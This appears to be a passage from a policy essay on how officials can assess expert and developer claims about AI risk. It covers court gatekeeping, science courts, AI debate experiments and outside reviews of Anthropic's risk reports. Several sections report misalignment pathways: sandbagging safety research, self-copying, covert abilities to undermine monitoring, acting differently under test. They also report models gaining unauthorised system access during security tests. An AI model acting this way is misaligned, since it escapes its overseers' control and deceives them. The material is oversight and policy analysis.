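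It is also unclear which field's expertise should count. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, and Levy argues that such judgments are typically unreliable. But estimating the risk from AI-assisted bioterrorism requires knowledge of AI, virology and terrorists, so nearly everyone who gives an estimate is judging something outside their field. Even experts in a neighbouring subject can go wrong, as the virologists did when they forecast the laboratory trial. Officials can reduce the problem by asking each specialist only about the step they know, which is easier if the developer has published a risk model with separate steps.

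An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference could arise because companies mostly funded studies of their more promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify suspicion.

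Many AI experts work for developers and own shares in them, which is a reason to discount a developer's statement that its own system is low-risk. An Anthropic employee who gives a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone is harder to assess. The estimate seems more believable because it appears to go against the employee's interest, but critics reply that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is, or encourage rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Some outside researchers have interests too, because they depend on donors who care about catastrophic risk. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every expert might be biased, and suspects that this is the usual situation.

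It helps to consider whether a particular claim serves the interests of whoever makes it, instead of looking for an unbiased person. A developer's report that its system has crossed a danger threshold is more credible than a report that it hasn't, because crossing the threshold means the developer has to pay for more safeguards.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Only specialists can now assess a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check it. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Levy objects that when track records are this easy to check, they have usually settled the dispute already. The disputes that persist are more like the one over COVID lockdowns, where experts still disagree about what the policy did. Track records help even less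 with AI extinction, because the tournament found no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views about it. They are more useful for narrower questions, such as how soon an AI system will pass a given test.

### Whether people use the evidence well

Anderson is optimistic because she thinks the tests are easy. She imagined a citizen with a high-school education who searches the web for "global warming" and reads the Wikipedia articles that come up. Within a few clicks, this person would find a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and a scientific literature review in which no paper rejected the theory. They would also find that most of the dissenting scientists hadn't published their objections in peer-reviewed journals.

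Anderson's demonstration is convincing for climate change, where agreement, credentials and publication records all favour the same side. The same search on AI extinction would turn up prizewinners who contradict each other. One of her warning signs is also hard to interpret. She distrusts scientists who refuse to share their data "for no good reason", but an AI developer has a very good reason not to publish its test questions about pathogens.

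Even for climate change, many Americans didn't reach the conclusion that Anderson's method supports. The share who believed that humans were causing global warming dropped from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010. Anderson blames misleading news reports, people's tendency to live and talk with others who share their politics, and "cultural cognition" (judging factual claims by how well they fit one's values).

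An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson describes, suggests that people who think they judge experts by their credentials may be influenced by whether the expert's view fits their own values. Participants saw photographs of supposed authors with strong academic qualifications. When an author said that global warming was a serious risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors said that the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. An official could guard against this by writing down what would make somebody an expert on a question before learning any candidate's view on it.

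Levy concludes that Goldman's tests mostly extend trust that people already have. People respect credentials from institutions they trust, so the tests will further mislead someone who trusts the wrong institutions. This seems right for a dispute between two camps that both have well-qualified scientists and practised speakers. But an official with a risk estimate doesn't always need to choose a camp. Two experts who disagree about extinction may both admit that nobody has measured a certain input to a risk model, which is useful to know whichever expert is right.

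### Judges as gatekeepers

American judges have had to assess experts for decades, usually without scientific training. From 1923 many courts followed the *Frye* rule, which allowed scientific evidence if the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this rule in federal courts with its decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. *Admitting Doubt* (2010), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, says that judges outsourced the decision to scientists under the old rule, and that the new one made judges separate good science from bad themselves.

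The Court suggested four things that judges could consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for using it;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that judges had some responsibility for screening experts, but didn't think the law required or allowed them to become "amateur scientists". He wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by the idea that a theory's scientific status depends on whether it is falsifiable (whether some possible observation would show it to be wrong), and he suspected that some other federal judges would be too.

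He was probably right about the judges. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rates. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the one test that lets a judge rely on what scientists think.

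*Daubert* did change what judges do. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports that federal judges were more likely in 1998 than in 1991 to examine expert evidence before trial and to limit or exclude it. But a judge can exclude more evidence without getting better at telling good evidence from bad.

Experiments suggest that this is roughly what happened. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, sent judges descriptions of a psychologist's research for a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as having no control group to compare the participants with. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor publication in a peer-reviewed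 journal made any difference. Judges with scientific training were better at noticing a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), but no better at noticing a missing control group.

In a later experiment about an intelligence test, most judges were willing to admit the evidence, again whether or not the test was reliable. They seem to have reacted to the type of evidence instead of its quality. In interviews with 41 state judges, Nir and Liu (2021, *What Do the Gatekeepers See?*) similarly found that the general reputation of a type of forensic evidence strongly influenced the judges. An official who trusts every figure from a "quantitative model", or distrusts every figure from an AI company, is making the same mistake.

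The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to catch flaws that judges missed. *Making Science Clear in Court*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that these safeguards work only sometimes. In it, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research, much of it her own. Lawyers rarely planned to ask about the flaws in a study, and they questioned a good study's methods as often as a bad one's. When a lawyer asked well-informed questions, jurors noticed a missing control group, but they didn't notice that a test was unreliable or measured the wrong thing.

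Opposing experts usually made jurors doubt both, regardless of whose science was better. The exception was an expert who used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws one at a time and explain how each undermined the conclusion. If a hearing on AI risk has one worried expert and one unworried expert each give a speech, legislators will probably doubt both too. It would be better to put one calculation on a screen and have both experts go through it line by line.

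A judge can also learn a lot by asking an expert a simple question. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2019) retells a story from Judge Jed Rakoff about a firearms examiner who wanted to testify in 2008 that shell casings from a crime scene matched the defendant's gun "to a reasonable scientific certainty". When Rakoff asked for the error rate of his method, the examiner answered "Zero". Someone who knows nothing about firearms can see that this is wrong, because no method that depends on human judgement has an error rate of zero. In a ruling that year, Rakoff let a firearms examiner say only that a match was "more likely than not".

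### The science court

If lay judges struggle with science, scientists could do the judging instead. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed this in the journal *Science* in 1967. He worried that when decisions mix scientific and political questions, the scientists who advise the government are often also campaigning for a particular result. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political and moral ones, and the advocates from the judges, and to publish the judges' findings. People came to call his proposal the science court.

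In 1976 a task force of a presidential advisory group, with Kantrowitz as its chairman, published a procedure for trying it out. It went roughly as follows:

1. A government agency with a decision to make chooses a dispute and identifies the factual questions that matter to it.
2. Each side gets a "case manager", who assembles its evidence and argues for it.
3. The organisers pick a panel of judges, who are capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. The case managers can object to judges they consider biased.
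4. Each case manager writes a list of factual statements, and the other side accepts or challenges each one.
5. A mediator tries to reword the challenged statements so that both sides can accept them.
6. The case managers argue about the remaining statements in front of the judges and cross-examine each other.
7. The judges publish the statements that both sides accept, together with their own findings on the rest. They don't recommend a policy.

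The task force defined a fact narrowly, as the result or expected result of an experiment or an observation of nature. Some claims about AI would qualify, such as "Access to this AI system raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points." A laboratory trial can test that claim, and judges could examine how well the existing trial does so. Amodei's 25% estimate would not qualify, nor would a developer's statement that a risk is "acceptable".

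The best-known attempt to hold a science court never reached a hearing. In the late 1970s, two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line from North Dakota across Minnesota farmland, and farmers were trying to stop them. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to consider whether the line was dangerous to health. The farmers worried about their health, but they also doubted that the line was needed and resented having it on their land, so they wanted the hearing to cover more than safety. The two sides never agreed on terms. The cooperatives finished the line, and opponents toppled more than a dozen of its towers.

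Critics of the science court had predicted this kind of trouble, arguing that facts and values don't separate as neatly as Kantrowitz hoped. Whoever decides to ask "Is the line safe?" instead of "Should it be here?" has already made a political choice. Values also affect the answer, because a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to call something safe. The best reply is that judges can publish a probability or a range instead of using words like "safe", and leave officials to decide what is tolerable. That deals with the problem of values in the answer, but not in the choice of question. In Minnesota, a perfect answer to the health question would still have left the farmers with a power line they didn't want.

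Another objection is that advocates make disagreements worse. A case manager who wants to win has no reason to volunteer a doubt, and a scientist with a moderate view may not fit on either side. Kovera's finding that opposing experts make jurors distrust everyone gives this objection some support. However, the task force's judges would have been scientists, not jurors, and its procedure tried to settle as much as possible by mediation before any arguments. The list of statements that both sides accept might well be more useful to an official than the verdicts.

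Expert judges don't solve Goldman's problem completely either, because the official now has to trust the judges. *Science Courts, People, and Prejudices*, an opinion piece from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, mentions a case in which a court appointed three experts from different fields and got three different answers. The piece favors keeping the existing system, in which a judge screens the evidence and a jury decides. That seems a little complacent given how poorly both judges and juries have done in experiments. The piece is more persuasive about the details of running a science court. Somebody has to choose the judges, decide which studies count as evidence, deal with conflicts of interest and decide who speaks last, and on a subject like AI each side would fight over every one of these choices.

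The science court never got the official test its designers wanted, so nobody knows whether its verdicts would have been accurate or whether the losing side would have accepted them.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The nearest thing to a science court on AI catastrophe was an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023, although it had no judges. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI, all specialists in the subject, and 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that divided them. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

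Before the discussions, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. Afterwards, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Evidence from the next few years will therefore probably not settle the extinction debate.

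The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause one of a broader set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, within the next thousand years. The median worried participant gave 40%. The sceptics largely expected change to be slower, and they wanted stronger evidence before believing that something unprecedented would happen this century. The worried group expected much more capable systems soon and thought that the burden of proof should fall on those who claimed that people could control them.

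With 11 people on each side, the medians depend on a handful of individuals, and the Institute chose the participants because they disagreed. The exercise can't show which group is right, but it does show that neither side held its view simply because it hadn't heard the other's arguments, which would have been the easiest kind of disagreement to fix. It is also more useful to officials than a vote. A law that makes sense if powerful AI arrives slowly may not make sense if it arrives by 2030, and officials can ask which of these a forecaster assumes.

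### Debates between AI systems

Computer scientists have been testing a small version of the science court as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie in such a debate than to expose one.

Most experiments imitate the gap between expert and novice with a reading test. The debaters can see a long story that the judge can't, and each argues for a different answer to a question about it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short arguments for both sides didn't help people answer correctly. But in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% without one.

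Much of that improvement probably came from the judges knowing which of the debaters' quotations were real. The judges couldn't read the story, but the software marked each quotation that appeared in it. A hearing on AI risk has no such software, although a clerk could do part of its job by checking every citation beforehand.

In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on subjects people already have opinions about. Their judges had to decide whether claims about COVID-19 and climate change were true after hearing either two AI systems argue opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by up to about ten percentage points overall. It helped people who started with mainstream views considerably more than sceptics, whose accuracy rose by about five points. This fits Levy's argument fairly well, since the sceptics most needed help and benefited less, although they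 did still benefit.

Debate may also stop working when the debaters are much cleverer than the judge. Engels and colleagues projected that debate across a large gap in ability would do barely better than guessing. All these experiments also used questions with known answers, so the researchers could check the judge's verdicts. Nobody can do that after a debate about the probability of extinction by 2100. Debates would make more sense on smaller questions, such as whether a developer's tests support its claim that a system can't help a novice make a virus.

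### A standing body for scientific consensus

Anderson's method works best where scientists have already said what they agree on, and some researchers want an organisation to produce such statements for AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. The paper suggests starting with a permanent working group, a track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

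The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, is a model for handling expert disagreement without a science court. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors with a range of specialties and nationalities. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they can't, they describe the disagreement in the report. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The process is slower than a science court and doesn't have advocates or a winner.

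The IPCC could build on decades of climate research, while AI researchers disagree even about basic questions. Rishi Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with very different views can agree on what to measure. He suggests starting with questions such as which tests of AI systems are valid, and whether the amount of computation used to train a system is a good guide to its danger. These are sensible choices, because a statement from independent researchers on whether success at hacking puzzles predicts real ransomware damage would help an official judge SaferAI's model, and specialists might be able to agree on one.

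He also acknowledges the criticism that consensus-seeking panels like the IPCC tend to concentrate on the expected outcome, where they can agree on numbers, and say less about extreme possibilities. This matters more for AI because experts disagree most about its extreme risks. An official could read a calm summary and wrongly conclude that the experts had considered a catastrophe and thought it unlikely, when they had failed to agree on what to say about it.

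Industry influence is a more immediate problem. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and people from those companies help lead it. Bommasani thinks it can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic. A conference can easily stop a Google employee from reviewing a Google paper, but if it excluded everyone with a financial interest in AI policy, it would lose many of the people who know the most about the newest systems.

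Other organisations already do part of the work. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and 96 experts wrote, summarises the evidence and identifies where scientists already agree. Bommasani wants it to keep to that role, since it already takes more than a hundred people many months to write. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. Bommasani wrote his proposal before the panel existed, and later added that the panel's role might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN that September.

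Whichever body writes it, an honest consensus report on extinction would have to state that qualified people's estimates run from almost zero to well above 10%. The report could still explain which assumptions lead to which estimates, as the adversarial collaboration began to do, and name the experts who dissent. Officials should also ask for a list of the authors' employers and for each author's estimate from before the discussions began. Without the earlier estimates, outsiders can't tell whether twenty authors reached the same view separately or followed one persuasive colleague.

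## What does an outside reviewer's opinion add?

A scientific panel can report what researchers agree on, but an official who has to act on one company's risk report needs to know whether that report is right. An outside reviewer who has read the company's private evidence may be able to help. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. It reviewed parts of both reports that Anthropic published in 2026, in February and August.

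### What Anthropic's ratings mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four dangers. It called the risk of the company's AI systems sabotaging the organisations that use them "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of people using AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from entirely new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

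An official needs to know what these ratings refer to. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would easily exceed the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53 but probably not Anthropic's, so a "very low" rating may not apply to such an attack. Anthropic also assesses two different risks. The first is how much its own systems add to the danger from other companies' systems, and the second is how much danger there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The first can be tiny because a competitor sells something equally dangerous.

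The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a more formal argument about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic lists eight pathways to disaster, such as an AI system quietly underperforming on safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It then divides the expected harm from these pathways into three parts, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

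expected harm = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment.

"Pervasive" misalignment appears in so many situations that tests would probably reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each part is a product:

chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

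Anthropic fills in the formula with words.

| Type of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known | High chance, low harm | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low chance, harm not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm | Low |

It also argues that little risk comes from pathways outside the eight, or from someone deliberately making a system misaligned.

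None of these words stands for a number. Mowshowitz notes that there is no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". This vagueness matters more once somebody multiplies the words together. Suppose "very low" means one in 1,000 and "somewhat low" means that safeguards would miss a tenth of the harm. Unknown pervasive misalignment then contributes one ten-thousandth of a full catastrophe. If the words mean one in 20 and 40%, it contributes one-fiftieth, which is 200 times as much. Both are ordinary readings, and one in 20 would fit the UN climate panel's "very unlikely". A reader can use the formula to see which quantities matter and dispute them one at a time, but nobody can calculate a total from it.

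A reader can still find an inconsistency, as Mowshowitz did by reading Anthropic's document. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberate misalignment "low", yet wrote that its arguments would probably still support "very low" for misalignment risk overall. The overall risk includes the risk from deliberate misalignment, so it can't be lower.

Anthropic raised its final rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", although the formula didn't produce the increase. It judged that the arguments supported the old rating, but chose the higher one because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access,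 but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Raising the rating was sensible, since an unexpected failure is a reason to trust the argument less. But it also means that someone overrode the calculation based on a general impression, and an official can't tell how bad the next incident would have to be to raise the rating from "low" to "medium".

### The claim that supports the others

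Most of the argument depends on Claim 1 in Anthropic's August report, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability here is an ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test its models. Finding no serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but only if the models lack such abilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

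The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, and bad at disguising what they are doing. Most of this evidence comes from tests, so it is partly circular, because a model with strong covert abilities might hide them from a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Ordinary use, in which models make plenty of visible mistakes, provides independent support, but an official should still ask a reviewer about Claim 1 first.

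Claim 1 also works like the maintenance crew that services both emergency pumps in a reactor. If it is wrong, several terms in the formula rise together. Take the lower reading above, one ten-thousandth of a catastrophe, and add a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. Suppose that in that case the chance of pervasive misalignment is one in 20 and safeguards miss 90% of the harm. That possibility alone contributes

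0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00225,

more than 20 times the original figure. These inputs are invented, but they show why a reviewer's doubts about one claim can matter more than approval of the other seven.

### May: the right answer for inadequate reasons

METR's May 2026 review dealt with the risk from automated research, which is that AI could take over so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from being able to do this. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show whether this was true, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

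METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could hardly support the conclusion. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

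Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger level in or out. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

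The logic also had a gap. Anthropic argued that its model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the overall direction. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. An official who heard only that "METR agreed with Anthropic" would not know what evidence METR used. The agreement supports this rating, but it gives no reason to trust Anthropic's next one if the company reaches it in the same way.

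### October and November: "low", with more doubts

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic said, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on safeguards and on training the models to behave well. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

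This affects how long an official can rely on the rating. A "low" that rests on good safeguards might still hold when a stronger model arrives, but one that rests on limited abilities has to be reassessed each time the abilities grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, added in November that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic had the same difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

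METR reviewed the risks from automated research again in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its research by less than that.

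Both of METR's conclusions can be true, because the threshold is meant to come well before the danger. But Anthropic had planned to finish certain protections by the time its models reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz thought several of them were still some way from finished. An official who wants to know whether the company is keeping to its plan would therefore learn more from METR's doubt about the threshold than from its agreement about the risk.

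### Access and the right to publish

The three reviews had very different terms.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The survey questions, some internal monitoring results, an internal review and written answers | Sensitive details, or the whole review by veto; it removed nothing |
| October, misalignment | Only the internal version of the August report | Any part, or the whole review by veto; it removed nothing |
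| November, automated research | The internal report and extensive other private data | Any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had the narrowest access, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Even so, it gave officials a judgement they could not have got from the public report. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report that judgement without publishing the examples.

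METR had much better access in November, but the public saw less of what it relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, explains that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that important evidence was missing. It also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

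An official reading the November assessment therefore still has to trust someone's judgement about evidence the official can't see. METR's judgement deserves more trust than Anthropic's on this point because METR doesn't sell the models. Readers are also much better off knowing that most of the key evidence is missing than assuming that all of it has been published.

Vetoes are more worrying than redactions because a vetoed review leaves no blacked-out passages to count. During the May review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Any official can easily ask for this protection. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. Asking the reviewer whether the redactions are justified would also help. In a 2025 trial of this process, Anthropic (2025) gave METR the full text and asked it to judge the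 redactions. METR's May review, however, did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the private evidence behind its report.

### What reviewers miss

A reviewer can judge only the evidence that somebody has found. When METR (2026) first reviewed Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because weeks of public use had produced no major incident. Its main reservation, according to METR's summary, was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. Nobody had yet discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a security test in January. The clean record was therefore less informative than it seemed, though this doesn't prove the rating was wrong.

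Preparing for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and reported three incidents. It found a fourth, the January incident, in August, and only because it was assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic says the incident was in a set of records that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

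Rep. Casar's office also provided useful information in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. The office noted that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. People without statistical training can ask when an incident happened, when the company noticed it and what prompted the company to look.

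Some parts of a report may get no outside review. METR's May review did not cover the sections of Anthropic's February report on chemical and biological weapons, so an official would have been mistaken to take METR's general approval as covering the whole report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure in August that one group of users had worked without some of its biological safeguards for eleven months. Anthropic also weakened one of its February verdicts in August, which Mowshowitz describes as a change from "very low" to "low".

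Reviews also arrive late. METR's judgement of the February report came out in May, when Anthropic already had a stronger model that the review didn't cover. Its reviews of the August report appeared three to four months after the date they describe.

### OpenAI's internal reviews

A review inside the company can happen sooner than METR's, so a reviewer can object before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A good safety case would be easier to examine than a set of verbal ratings because it has to connect each claim to its evidence.

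An internal reviewer works for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic runs a check before its staff begin using a new model widely. Mowshowitz reports that this check is much shorter than the later assessment, consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions. An official who hears that a model "passed review" should ask whether the reviewers could have stopped it, whether they have ever stopped one, and whether anyone outside the company read the safety case.

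Ideally, an outside reviewer would have METR's November access and OpenAI's timing. The drawback for the developer is that it would have to wait for the reviewer's answer.

### Reviewers who depend on the companies they review

An outside reviewer can be formally independent and still depend on the client for business, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, so an agency that demanded better evidence risked losing the business to a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated that highly that year were later downgraded. The conflict of interest doesn't explain all of the failure, because the agencies' models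 were also poor and house prices fell further than most people expected.

The best evidence on how to get auditors to report truthfully comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

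METR's position is different, because it raises money from donors and its reputation depends on being credible to people outside the industry. An official should still ask what it receives from the companies it reviews, including free use of their models. It probably depends more on access, because a reviewer that embarrasses a developer may get fewer documents for the next review or be replaced by another reviewer. Financial regulators worry about a related problem when auditors also sell advice. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred US audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A METR staff member has tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses in it. That work is valuable, but somebody else should probably judge whether the improved monitoring is good enough.

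METR's published record is fairly reassuring so far. It told readers that a report did not support its own conclusion, even though the company that wrote the report could have vetoed the review. But it has agreed with Anthropic's final rating every time. METR has at least said that it would have changed its mind in May if there had been no outside evidence about Opus 4.6.

Lawmakers want to turn this kind of reviewing into a regulated profession. California has begun with SB 813, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft in the House proposes licensed private verifiers at the federal level. Licensing can exclude incompetent reviewers, but reviewers will still have an incentive to be lenient if the developer can choose among the licence holders, as bond issuers chose among rating agencies. The Gujarat experiment suggests having a public body assign the verifier, pay it from a common fund and recheck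 some of its work. For AI, the law would also have to guarantee access, so that a developer couldn't punish a critical verifier by withholding documents. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play a small part in this because it can already request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August one.

Licensed verifiers would also need something definite to verify. Nuclear peer reviewers compare a plant's risk model with a written standard, and financial auditors check accounts against accounting rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She wants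 companies to publish more of the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. If a law licensed verifiers before those standards existed, officials could receive certificates whose meaning depended mostly on who had signed them.

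## Which checks can an outsider run, and do they separate sound models from numerology?

Until verifiers have standards to apply, officials will have to do some of the checking themselves. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state-of-the-art risk modelling that the EU's Code requires would look like. But officials in other fields have long relied on calculations they couldn't redo, and some have written down what they learned.

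### Aids for people who use other people's models

An outsider can ask which year's prices a model uses without understanding the model. In August 2012 Britain's transport department awarded the West Coast rail franchise to FirstGroup. Seven weeks later it cancelled the award because it had miscalculated the financial guarantee each bidder had to provide. Officials had used a model built for another purpose. They had also treated its results, which were in 2010 prices, as if they already allowed for inflation, so the guarantees were far too small. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

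The UK government then reviewed its modelling and published guidance, *The Aqua Book* (2015), which the Government Analysis Function revised as *The AQuA Book* (2025). Beeley, in notes on the guidance also titled *The Aqua Book*, traces it to the franchise failure and lists the three roles it separates: commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and assuring its quality. The commissioner is usually not a modeller, but has to make sure that the analysts understand the question and the consequences of getting it wrong.

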